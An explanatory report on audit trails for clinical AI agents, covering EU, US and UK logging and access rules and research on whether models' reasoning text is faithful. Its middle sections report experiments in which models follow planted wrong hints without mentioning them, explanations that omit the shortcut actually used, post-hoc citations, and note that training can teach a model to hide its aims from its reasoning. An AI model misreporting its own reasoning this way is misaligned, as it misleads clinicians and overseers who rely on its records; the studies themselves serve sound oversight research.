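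Kevin Dunnahoo, an auditor at the consultancy Protiviti, says in IT Brew's *How to prepare for a healthcare AI audit* that a healthcare organization is more likely to face an audit from its own board than from a regulator. Ryan Meehan of the compliance firm Schellman advises hospitals to keep risk assessments of their suppliers and records of how they configured their agents. In the warfarin case, a record of who limited the medication search to the hospital's own orders would be more useful than many pages of reasoning text.

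The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. This condition is the closest American law comes to requiring software to give reasons, but it concerns what the clinician can see at the time and creates no duty to store it. The exemption would be hard to claim for an agent that acts without a clinician. Manufacturers of regulated devices must keep complaint files and report deaths and serious injuries, but the device rules contain no general duty to record every run. There is also little regulatory precedent for agents. Lu and colleagues reviewed agents in pathology and found none with regulatory clearance to make diagnoses autonomously.

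Britain has no counterpart to Article 12. Its most distinctive record is the hazard log, which two NHS clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for healthcare organizations, have long required. The log lists what could go wrong with a health IT system and how the organization controls each danger. It could show whether anyone had foreseen that the medication list might be incomplete, but not what an agent did for one patient.

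### Who may obtain the trail

Regulators have the clearest rights of access. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, authorities can obtain a provider's automatic logs if they give reasons, and Article 26 obliges deployers to cooperate with them. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can request documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. That authority can demand the documents from the provider or the hospital.

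A hospital is in a weaker position than a regulator if the supplier runs the agent on the supplier's own computers. The retention duty covers only logs under the hospital's control, so the hospital should secure access to the rest by contract. The AI Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including the AI model. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Since compliance does not require reasoning text, the agreement is unlikely to make model companies release the raw reasoning they now withhold.

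Suppliers depend on hospitals to tell them about harm. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the supplier first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This does not entitle the supplier to see the patient's whole chart.

Patients' access rests mainly on privacy law. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them, within limits that protect others. The woman's medication list in the execution log is personal data, and the agent's reasoning text about her most likely is too. She can therefore probably ask for that text if the hospital has stored it, though no rule obliges the hospital to do so. In the United States, HIPAA gives patients access to the records that hospitals use to make decisions about them. Whether an agent's logs count as such records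 may depend on how the hospital uses them.

Patients may not know that there is anything to request. The AI Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only if the system falls under Annex III. This excludes agents that are high-risk only as medical devices.

### Privacy against completeness

The GDPR requires a hospital to hold no more personal data than it needs, for no longer than it needs them, even if an investigator would like it to keep everything. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) applies these principles to logs by calling for retention and deletion policies that keep only necessary records. The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules, which gives hospitals a firm reason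 to keep the required logs for that long, but they need a separate justification for keeping anything beyond that.

Keeping reasoning text is harder to justify than keeping an execution log. The text can repeat sensitive details from the chart or speculate about a diagnosis the patient does not have, and hospitals cannot cite a logging rule that requires them to keep it. Encrypted reasoning from a commercial model is even harder to justify, because the hospital would be storing data about a patient that it cannot read, check or explain to her. But deleting too much can destroy useful evidence. For example, removing the medication list from the log would destroy the evidence that warfarin was missing.

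### The warfarin case under these rules

The table shows how the rules would probably treat the entries in the sample trail if the hospital were in the EU, the agent were a high-risk medical device and the grace period did not apply. It also includes the American audit-controls standard for comparison.

| Entry | AI Act, from August 2028 | HIPAA audit controls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the chart | Not named, but probably a relevant event | Required as activity involving patient data |
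| The medication search, its limits and its result | Depends on whether the supplier identified incomplete lists as a hazard | Activity required, level of detail open |
| Reasoning text | Not required | Not required |
| Draft antibiotic order | Not named, but probably needed for monitoring | Activity required, level of detail open |
| The physician's acceptance | Not named for medical systems, but useful proof of oversight | Activity required, level of detail open |

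The limits of the system's search are the most important thing to log, but they are also among the entries least certain to be required. Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys the system and controls its input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A medication list without outside prescriptions might fail that test, but the failure would be hard to prove if the log left out the limits of the search.

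The six-month minimum is long enough for a bleed that happens within days, provided someone connects it to the order. If the physician signed on 1 September 2028, the minimum would end on 1 March 2029. A family that complained in 2030 might find that the hospital had lawfully deleted the log, unless it had kept the log after reporting the incident or because it expected to need it in court. CEN's draft standard would help where a hazard can cause irreversible harm, because providers would have to plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

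## Whether the recorded reasoning is what produced the decision

An audit trail can be complete, lawful and protected against tampering without showing whether its reasoning text describes how the model reached its decision. In the warfarin case, participants at the conference wanted to know whether the agent's sentence about "no interacting medicines" had influenced the order at all.

### Faithful, plausible and accurate

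Reasoning text is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. The decision itself is accurate if it is right for the patient. Any combination of these three properties can occur, as the constructed examples below show. In every row, the patient is a woman on warfarin who has a urinary infection, so the agent should avoid trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

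| Decision | Stated reason | What actually decided it | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the drug (right) | It interacts with her warfarin | The warfarin entry in her chart | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the drug (right) | It interacts with her warfarin | The agent always picks the first antibiotic on the hospital's menu | Yes | No |
| Avoids the drug (right) | Another antibiotic comes first on the menu | The order of the menu | No | Yes |
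| Avoids the drug (right) | Her blood group | The warfarin entry in her chart | No | No |
| Proposes the drug (wrong) | Her medication list shows no interacting medicines | The medication list, which lacks warfarin | Yes | Yes |
| Proposes the drug (wrong) | Her medication list shows no interacting medicines | The agent proposes this drug for every urinary infection | Yes | No |
| Proposes the drug (wrong) | The previous patient received it | The previous patient's order | No | Yes |
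| Proposes the drug (wrong) | Her blood group | The previous patient's order | No | No |

The stored sentence in the warfarin case would be the same whether the agent based its decision on the incomplete list or proposes this drug for everyone. The hospital can prevent the next bleed by fixing the list only if the agent used it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It does not have to list every internal calculation, but each stated step must matter to the answer, and the answer must depend on the stated reasoning. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they relax this condition because a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning.

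In one example, researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on a stored shortcut for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its explanation described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It left out the shortcut, and nobody could have detected that by reading the explanation.

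The tools that medical educators use to grade clinical reasoning would not detect it either. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that these tools generally assume that what someone writes is a meaningful account of their reasoning. That assumption is already doubtful for trainees and much more so for language models. The review calls faithfulness the weakest dimension of current evaluation and identifies only one clinical study that tested it by removing possible causes of the decision. At least two such studies exist, and a few others test faithfulness with different methods, but the literature is small.

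### Hints in exam questions

Outsiders cannot observe what happens inside a commercial model, so they change its input and see how that affects its output. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. It used 100 questions drawn at random from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model had to explain its reasoning as part of its answer, so the experiments test explanations written on request, not the hidden reasoning that suppliers withhold. Such an explanation is often all that a hospital's audit trail contains.

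In one experiment, the researchers added a line to each question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." Without a hint, the models answered 87% to 91% of the questions correctly. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted answer in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and their accuracy fell to 26%, 20% and 13%. The explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases.

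Claude chose the wrong hinted answer about as often when it did not mention the hint (39 of 49 cases) as when it did (41 of 51 cases; both counts are calculated from the published rates). Few of these matches can be coincidences, because Claude's answer differed from its unhinted answer in 77% of the cases with a wrong hint. An investigator who assumed that an unmentioned hint had played no part would usually have been wrong.

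The setup is artificial, however. A model may reasonably treat a line that states the correct answer as an answer key. When asked to explain its reasoning in two to four sentences, it may then give the medical case for that answer rather than describe how it chose it. The researchers also detected acknowledgments by searching for set phrases containing the word "hint", so they may have missed subtle ones. Still, an agent in a clinic could adopt a wrong diagnosis suggested by a referral letter and write a persuasive justification that never mentions the letter.

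Another experiment tested whether the position of an answer influenced the models. The researchers showed each model three solved examples in which the correct answer was always B, then asked a new question. The models rarely chose B when it was wrong. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but position hardly affected the choices, so there was little to mention. The study also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers to patients' questions. These ratings measure how explanations strike readers, not whether the explanations are faithful.

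### What the removals measured

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasons caused the answers. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with the word REDACTED and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer. The researchers concluded that the stated steps often do not drive the models' predictions, and that removing a quotation improved an answer more often than it harmed one.

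The procedure gives weak support to the first conclusion because it alters the question, not the reasoning step. In the paper's own example, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and white blood cells containing large pockets of microbes. These findings suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The first reasoning step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections". After the researchers removed those words, the question still included the boy's several hospital stays for bacterial infections, his silver hair and the abnormal blood cells. A specialist would give the same diagnosis either way. An unchanged answer in such a case shows that the question contained more clues than necessary, but not whether the model used the one it cited.

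The damage rate is the share of initially right answers that removals made wrong, and the rescue rate is the share of initially wrong answers that removals made right. The rescue rate was higher for all three models, though only GPT-5's difference was clearly different from zero. This does not mean that removals helped more than they harmed, because the models had few wrong answers to begin with. GPT-5 started with 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones.

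The table uses the published rates to show how many answers per 100 questions an average removal would change. The last two columns are calculated from rounded values.

| Model | Right at first | Damage rate | Rescue rate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 31% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 11% | 14% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 22% | 8.0 | 2.4 |

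All three models lost more right answers than they gained, so their accuracy fell. The quoted passages therefore helped the models to some extent. For Claude, the paper reports a fall of 1 percentage point in its text and 8 in its appendix, and the arithmetic supports 8. Afolabi and colleagues call their negative scores likely evidence of unfaithfulness rather than proof, and they note that removing one step at a time can't show how several steps work together.

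### Other experiments on medical reasoning

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a similar test of six models, five of them open-weight, on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, with model averages from 13% to 33%. The share was lower when the model's original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox, and suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

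A less troubling explanation is that models tend to answer a question correctly when it contains many clues that point the same way, so no single clue is necessary. When a model is unsure, its answer may change from one run to the next even if nothing is removed. The study's data fit this explanation. The more consistently a model gave the same answer over ten runs, the less often a removal changed it (a correlation of −0.47). The researchers did not correct their score for changes that would have occurred anyway, which they could have done by asking each unaltered question again and subtracting the changes they saw.

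The paper's worked example raises another problem. GPT-4o-mini inferred that a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that often lowers parathyroid hormone. Deleting the heart defect changed the model's answer, while deleting the facial features did not. The paper also counts DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function as genuine causes of the answer. But its printed summary of the case mentions neither, and low parathyroid hormone is the answer the model chose, so it is hard to see what could have been deleted from the case description to test them.

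The study also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its cited concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%. Much of the gap between models may therefore come from differences in wording or in which concepts a model happens to list, rather than from different reasons for the same answer.

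Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the reasoning text itself in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They generated about 364,000 answers from 14 models on four sets of medical questions. In one test, they altered the reasoning but not the question, for example by deleting a step, cutting the text in half or replacing a decisive word, and had the model continue from the altered version. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. In another test, nine open-weight models answered with and without written reasoning, and the typical model did slightly better without it.

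These results suggest that the models did not need the written reasoning to answer exam questions, but do not show that the models did not use it. The model still had the full question when it continued from the damaged reasoning, so it could have detected the error and solved the problem again.

In a further test, researchers changed a clinical detail in the question and checked whether the model's reasoning reflected the change. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. The table shows the results for such edits across the open-weight models. The 7.6% and 16.6% were calculated from the published figures.

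| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize the 72.9%, which they call the chain-decoupling rate. But two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. So the models were usually right to keep their answers, and a text may reasonably leave out a detail that makes no difference. The mountain sickness example is worse than an omission, because the text repeats a word that is no longer in the question.

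The 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed but the reasoning never mentioned the edit are better evidence of unfaithful explanations. The models always chose the most likely next word, which removes most of the chance variation between runs, so the edit probably caused the change. A reader of the stored text would not have found that cause. Both clinicians judged 10 of 75 changed answers harmful.

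Two important limits of the study are that most of its models are small by current standards, and that the researchers could not calculate the decoupling rate for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 because they had stored only those models' final answers. They call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did. They say their tests establish only that reasoning is decorative, and that decorative text may still help a reader check an answer.

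Explanations of medical images have similar problems. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, altered the text and images in questions about chest X-rays and scored the explanations of six models. Commercial models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4% on causal attribution, which measures whether an explanation credits what influenced the answer, although some open-source models answered as accurately as the commercial ones. Scores for clinical fidelity were much closer, at 36.1% for commercial models and 31.7% for open-source models. The automated scores for attribution agreed fairly well with radiologists' judgments, but those for whether an explanation sounded suitably confident hardly agreed with them. The study also found that a model could acknowledge a planted cue without basing its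 explanation on the evidence.

*MedOmni-45°*, a benchmark from Ji, Guo and colleagues, is the largest hint experiment. It adds seven types of misleading hint, in two versions each, to 1,804 medical questions and compares the answers with those given without hints. Seven models produced more than 189,000 answers. The benchmark merges accuracy, faithfulness and resistance to the hints into one score, expressed as an angle. No model passed the ideal of 45 degrees, and the best, QwQ-32B, reached 43.81. This suggests that models struggle to be accurate and safe at once, but a hospital can't tell from the combined score how often an explanation omits what influenced the answer.

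### The argument against treating reasoning text as evidence

These experiments can seem to justify the sweeping conclusion that reasoning text is not evidence of why an agent acted.

1. Reasoning text is evidence of why a model made a decision only if it reflects the causes of that decision.
2. If a stated reason was a cause, removing it would change the decision.
3. In medical tests, removing a stated reason seldom changes the decision, and models often fail to mention hints that did change it.
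4. Results from exam questions also apply to agents that work on patients' records.
5. Reasoning text is therefore not evidence of why an agent acted.

Each premise has some support, but none is secure as it stands.

Removing a cause does not always change the outcome. Suppose a physician avoids penicillin because the chart lists an allergy and the patient wears an allergy bracelet. Either one alone would have led to the same decision, so removing them one at a time would make each look irrelevant, even though both were reasons. The same applies to the baby boy's silver hair and infections.

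Language models also have redundant routes to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe research on the Hydra effect, in which one part of a model takes over when another is blocked. When a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" does not change its answer, so Barez and colleagues count the step as causally irrelevant. One could object that the step was one of several sufficient causes.

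Which view is more useful depends on what the investigator wants to know. To prevent another bleed, a hospital needs to find something that would have changed the order, so a reason is of little help if three others would have led to the same order. That reason may still help explain how the agent approached the case. However, redundancy does not excuse the record when a model follows a wrong hint and does not mention it.

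Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue against calling an explanation unfaithful just because it omits a hint. They gave three small open-weight models general-knowledge and reasoning questions with misleading hints. At least 80% of the explanations failed the usual test because they did not mention a hint that had changed the answer.

They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. When they replaced the whole explanation with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one. They also altered the models to erase the information in a single stated step. For one Llama model, at least half of the explanations suitable for this test contained a step whose erasure changed the answer. A Gemma model did better on the three-dot test and worse on the erasure test. An explanation can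 therefore count as faithful or unfaithful depending on the test.

Replacing the text with dots tests whether the explanation affected the decision, while the hint test checks whether the explanation mentioned a particular cause. An explanation can strongly affect the decision and still omit the hint, and an omitted cause may be the most important thing for an audit to find.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that an explanation may omit a hint because it is short rather than because it misrepresents the model's reasoning. They had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, this chance rose to almost 90% over 16 explanations for the Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. It hardly rose for any of the three models when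 the hint was hidden in formatting or visual marks.

The 90% is less reassuring for a hospital than it sounds. If a model mentions a hint with probability p in each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^16

If p is only 13%, this comes to 89%. The example assumes the same probability for every question, but it shows how a model that usually omits the hint can still do well over many attempts. An audit trail contains only one explanation, from the run that led to the order.

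Their other argument is stronger. They measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the explanation. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model chooses the hinted answer when it sees question x and explanation c. With h marking the hinted question and the explanation the model wrote after seeing it, the two effects, averaged over many questions, are:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

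indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the probability is 20% with the original question and explanation. Adding the hint to the question while keeping the original explanation raises it to 35%, a direct effect of 15 points. Using the original question with the explanation written under the hint raises it to 50%, an indirect effect of 30 points. In this invented example, the hint affects the answer more through the explanation than directly.

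For the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. The explanations therefore helped produce the answers, even though they never mentioned the hint. The researchers do not claim that all explanations are faithful. They also report that the program they used to detect mentions of hints was unreliable, with a precision of 36%, although a stricter check of the dots and forgetting tests gave the same results.

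This shows that reasoning text can influence a decision, but it doesn't make the text a reliable record of the causes. Suppose a referral letter wrongly stated that the woman took no blood thinners, and the agent then wrote a convincing case for the antibiotic without citing the letter. The text would have contributed to the order, yet people reading it at the conference would not learn about the letter. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but maintain that any notable amount is dangerous.

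### What an investigator can still use

Reasoning text can be useful even if it doesn't fully account for a decision. Whether or not it is faithful, it is reliable evidence of what the physician read. A physician who read "Reviewed current medications" had reason to think the agent had completed the check, which matters when people at the conference ask why nobody looked further. The text can also expose an error by contradicting the rest of the trail, as it did in *PhysicianBench*.

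It is also more informative when an agent mentions an influence than when it doesn't. If the agent writes that it followed a referral letter, the investigator knows to examine the letter, but if it mentions no letter, the investigator can't rule out that one influenced the decision. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish text that leaves out a shortcut, which can be useful once someone has validated it, from text that invents a justification for an answer suggested by a hint, which is actively misleading. An investigator may not be able to tell the two apart by reading them.

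Barez and colleagues recommend using reasoning text for communication and for monitoring AI systems, but want any claim that it explains a decision to be backed by evidence from other tests. Similarly, developers of frontier models generally consider the text useful for catching misbehavior but not a guaranteed account of how the model reached its answer. Medical researchers are often less cautious. Among 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, Barez and colleagues found 35 on medical AI, and 14 of those made central claims that would fail if the text were unfaithful.

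Zohny points out that physicians also give reasons that did not drive their decisions, so some would call this standard unfair. Barez and colleagues reply that people in critical professions can be questioned and checked against documents and licenses, while users often accept a model's text without checking it. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims from its written reasoning, and that researchers may examine a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. Their first point applies only where hospitals fail to check, because a hospital that compares the reasoning text with the execution log and the patient's outside prescriptions is already checking the agent much as it would check a physician.

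### From exam questions to agents

An exam question gives the model all the facts at once, so it may have an answer before it writes anything, whereas a clinical agent has to find the facts first. Several researchers argue that on harder tasks a model can't reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, and Barez and colleagues agree that faithfulness may vary from task to task. Training models to reason at length also seems to make their reasoning more faithful. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. But R1 still omitted 41% of them, and Xu and colleagues found that their two reasoning-trained models usually kept the same answer when much of their reasoning was removed.

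An agent's text may also have more influence than an exam explanation, because the model can receive it again before each new step. If an agent writes "no interacting medicines" early on, it may rely on that statement twenty steps later without rechecking the medication list. If the statement was wrong, it would still be a real cause of the order.

None of these experiments tested an agent that searches patients' records and proposes treatment. Jiang and colleagues say that researchers still have to design ways to measure whether reasoning about long records is faithful. In the warfarin case, a reader can't tell from the reasoning text alone whether the medication list affected the decision. To find out, someone would have to add warfarin to the list, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again.

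## Records that can be checked and re-run

If an audit trail contains claims that reviewers can test, they don't have to trust the model's account of itself. They can look up a source the model cited, change an intermediate step and see whether the answer changes, or remove a finding from the stored input and rerun the decision. These tests address narrower questions than why the model acted, but their results don't depend on its own explanation.

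### Answers linked to sources

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) describes a system that would cite a source for every statement in its advice. Software would search a curated collection of guidelines, drug databases and research papers, then give the model the best passages to write from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Each document would carry its date, version and strength of evidence. Before the clinician saw the answer, a second AI program would check that the cited passages supported it. The log would hold the question, the patient data consulted, the documents retrieved, and the passages and intermediate steps behind each claim.

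In one example, a clinician asks how much fluid to give a patient with low blood pressure and suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system recommends 30 milliliters per kilogram of body weight, links to a 2021 international guideline, and labels the advice a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. But the 2021 edition downgraded this recommendation from strong to weak. The clinician could not detect the mistake from the answer alone but could find it quickly by following the link.

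The system has been proposed but not built. Alu and Oluwadare write that a clinician or regulator could "replay" the audit record, meaning read what the system retrieved and wrote. To run the decision again, an investigator would also need the patient data, but the log stores only hashes of that data, and nobody can rebuild a medication list from its hash.

A citation can also be correct even though the model never used the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the software retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A model that knows from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer first and then cite any passage that agrees. The answer looks the same as one that came from the passage. Wallat and colleagues call this way of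 citing post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open-weight model with stricter controls. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that sentence to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that had been trained to search, with rewards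 for correct answers, did no better.

Their control matters for every experiment that edits an input. They ran the same question without the planted words and subtracted:

effect of the edit = share of edited runs with the outcome − share of unedited runs with the outcome

In one variation, they planted the words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages in every unedited run and in 79% to 90% of the edited runs, so the planted words had not caused those citations. Without the unedited runs, the result would have looked like widespread misattribution. The deletion test by Bolla and colleagues lacked this comparison.

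The planting test shows that a model can choose a citation by matching words rather than meaning. It does not show whether the passage the model first cited had shaped the answer. Checking that would require removing the passage and running the question again, and even then the model might repeat a well-known guideline from its training. The test also used general questions rather than medical ones.

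In the warfarin case, the agent could have cited an infection guideline that does recommend trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The citation would have been correct, and perhaps faithful, but the woman would still have bled because the mistake concerned her medicines, not the guideline. A link to the agent's medication search would have been more useful.

### Editing the steps between question and answer

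Some systems, such as the Agent Execution Record, require the model to fill in a checklist or complete another structured step before it decides. One attraction is that an expert could correct the decision by correcting an item. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works on twelve open-weight models.

The researchers chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structured step into the answer: grading chemistry answers, checking factual claims, checking statements against tables, and tracing short computer programs. Suppose a grading rubric has three items worth 3, 2 and 1 points. If the model marks the first two as met, the rule gives a score of 5. If the researchers then change the second item to "not met", the rule gives 3, and a model that still answers 5 is probably not using the rubric.

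Let M be the structured step, C the rule, and Y the model's decision. M* and Y* are the step after the researchers' edit and the decision that follows it. A model passes the strict test on a case if

Y = C(M) and Y* = C(M*)

Many models met the first condition but not the second. Adding the second condition lowered the share of cases that passed by an average of 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched its program trace in 74% of cases, but met both conditions in 16%. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models can work out the result directly from the program and ignore the trace.

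A physician who corrects a checklist needs the correction to take effect, whatever the reason a model fails to use it. The standard instructions did not mention that anyone might have edited the step, so it was somewhat reasonable for a model to rely on the question when the two conflicted. When the researchers told two of the models to treat the structured step as authoritative, results improved on some tasks and got worse on others. The models were also generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error, which is the opposite of what a supervising physician would want.

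The problem largely disappeared when the model passed the structured step to a separate program that calculated the answer, rather than applying the rule itself. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task, partly because the model now only had to copy the edited step accurately.

The experiments included no medical task and covered only decisions that follow from a formula. The models were of moderate size, and those with a reasoning mode had it turned off. Still, the results have a practical lesson for hospitals. A physician who adds warfarin to the medication list can be sure the change will take effect if ordinary software blocks trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole whenever warfarin is listed, but not if a model only reads the list before writing an order.

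### How Decision2Care works

Most clinical decisions have no formula, but software can still separate the model's judgment from the action that follows. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built Decision2Care, an agent whose model writes no text. It uses a decision model, also called a System 1 or System One model. This kind of model receives a state, such as a report or an image, with one or more questions, and returns a probability for every possible answer in a single pass (*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, 2026). Decision2Care mainly used Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI.

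A second component, the controller, is an ordinary program with fixed rules. Together they work up a patient as follows.

1. The controller gives the model the current state, which at first contains the patient's history and sex.
2. It asks which action should come next: a physical examination, vital signs, laboratory tests, imaging, a review of home medicines, or the final diagnosis. The model returns a probability for each option, and these add up to 1. The controller takes the most probable action.
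3. For most actions, the controller then asks yes-or-no questions about individual items, such as whether to order a particular blood test now. It selects items with a probability of at least 0.50. For imaging, it takes the most probable study.
4. It retrieves the results from the patient's record, adds them to the state and returns to step 2.
5. When the final diagnosis becomes the most probable action, the model chooses a code from the standard classification of diseases, starting with broad chapters and ending with a specific code.

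The software stores each question, the state at that moment, all the probabilities and the rule the controller applied. Suppose the stored probabilities were 0.60 for imaging, 0.30 for laboratory tests and 0.10 for everything else. Anyone could then confirm that the rule led to imaging, and could ask the model the same question again.

One patient came to the emergency department with abdominal pain shortly after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to inflammation of the removed gallbladder and only 0.05 to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after one of the chest, and the agent reached the correct diagnosis.

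The agent selects treatment in the same way. For a patient with appendicitis and a recorded allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, it first chose a combination that included ceftriaxone. An allergy check flagged ceftriaxone, then a related drug in the second combination, and the third combination passed. A reviewer can see all three choices. In the warfarin case, such a record would show whether the agent had checked the antibiotic against the patient's home medicines. Bao and colleagues list checks for allergies, kidney function, bleeding risks and duplicate medicines, but not for interactions between drugs.

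### How accurate it was

Bao and colleagues tested the agent on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering twelve diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, an agent that writes its reasoning and tool calls as text, using three language models. They ran each system five times on every case.

| System | Mean accuracy | Median time per case | Cost of one run through all cases |
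|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $20.50 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $69.10 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $79.70 |

Decision2Care's accuracy was within the range of the text-writing agents, as Bao and colleagues say, but near the bottom of it. It made about five more errors per 100 patients than Claude Sonnet 5. A hospital that chose Decision2Care for the record it keeps would have to decide whether that record was worth the extra errors. More than half of the difference in accuracy from the two better configurations came from cases of gallbladder inflammation, which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. Two other decision models did better on that disease with the same controller, so the format may not be the cause.

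The average also depends heavily on the mix of diseases. The agent recognized 99.9% of appendicitis cases, which made up more than a quarter of the admissions, but only 46% of pneumonia cases.

An AI judge rated 88% of Decision2Care's drug decisions as consistent with guidelines, compared with 59% to 80% for MIRA-v2 and 81% for the care the hospital documented on the first day. This comparison covered 355 admissions that every system had diagnosed correctly, so it doesn't show what the agent prescribes after a wrong diagnosis.

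### Removing evidence

Because the agent stores its state and answers quickly, the researchers could remove one kind of evidence and ask for the diagnosis again. The table shows how accuracy changed among patients who had that kind of evidence.

| Evidence removed | Patients | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase, two pancreatic enzymes | 152 | −9.9 points |
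| The same enzymes, in pancreatitis only | 37 | −54.1 points |

Removing the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. The pattern makes medical sense, because doctors rely on these enzymes to diagnose pancreatitis. In patients with pancreatitis, removing any other single source did not change accuracy.

In these tests the researchers removed evidence from the finished chart and repeated only the diagnosis, so the agent could not order anything else to fill the gap. They also repeated whole work-ups under two harder conditions. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4% without the patient's history, and to 22.2% when they replaced the decisive results with normal ones.

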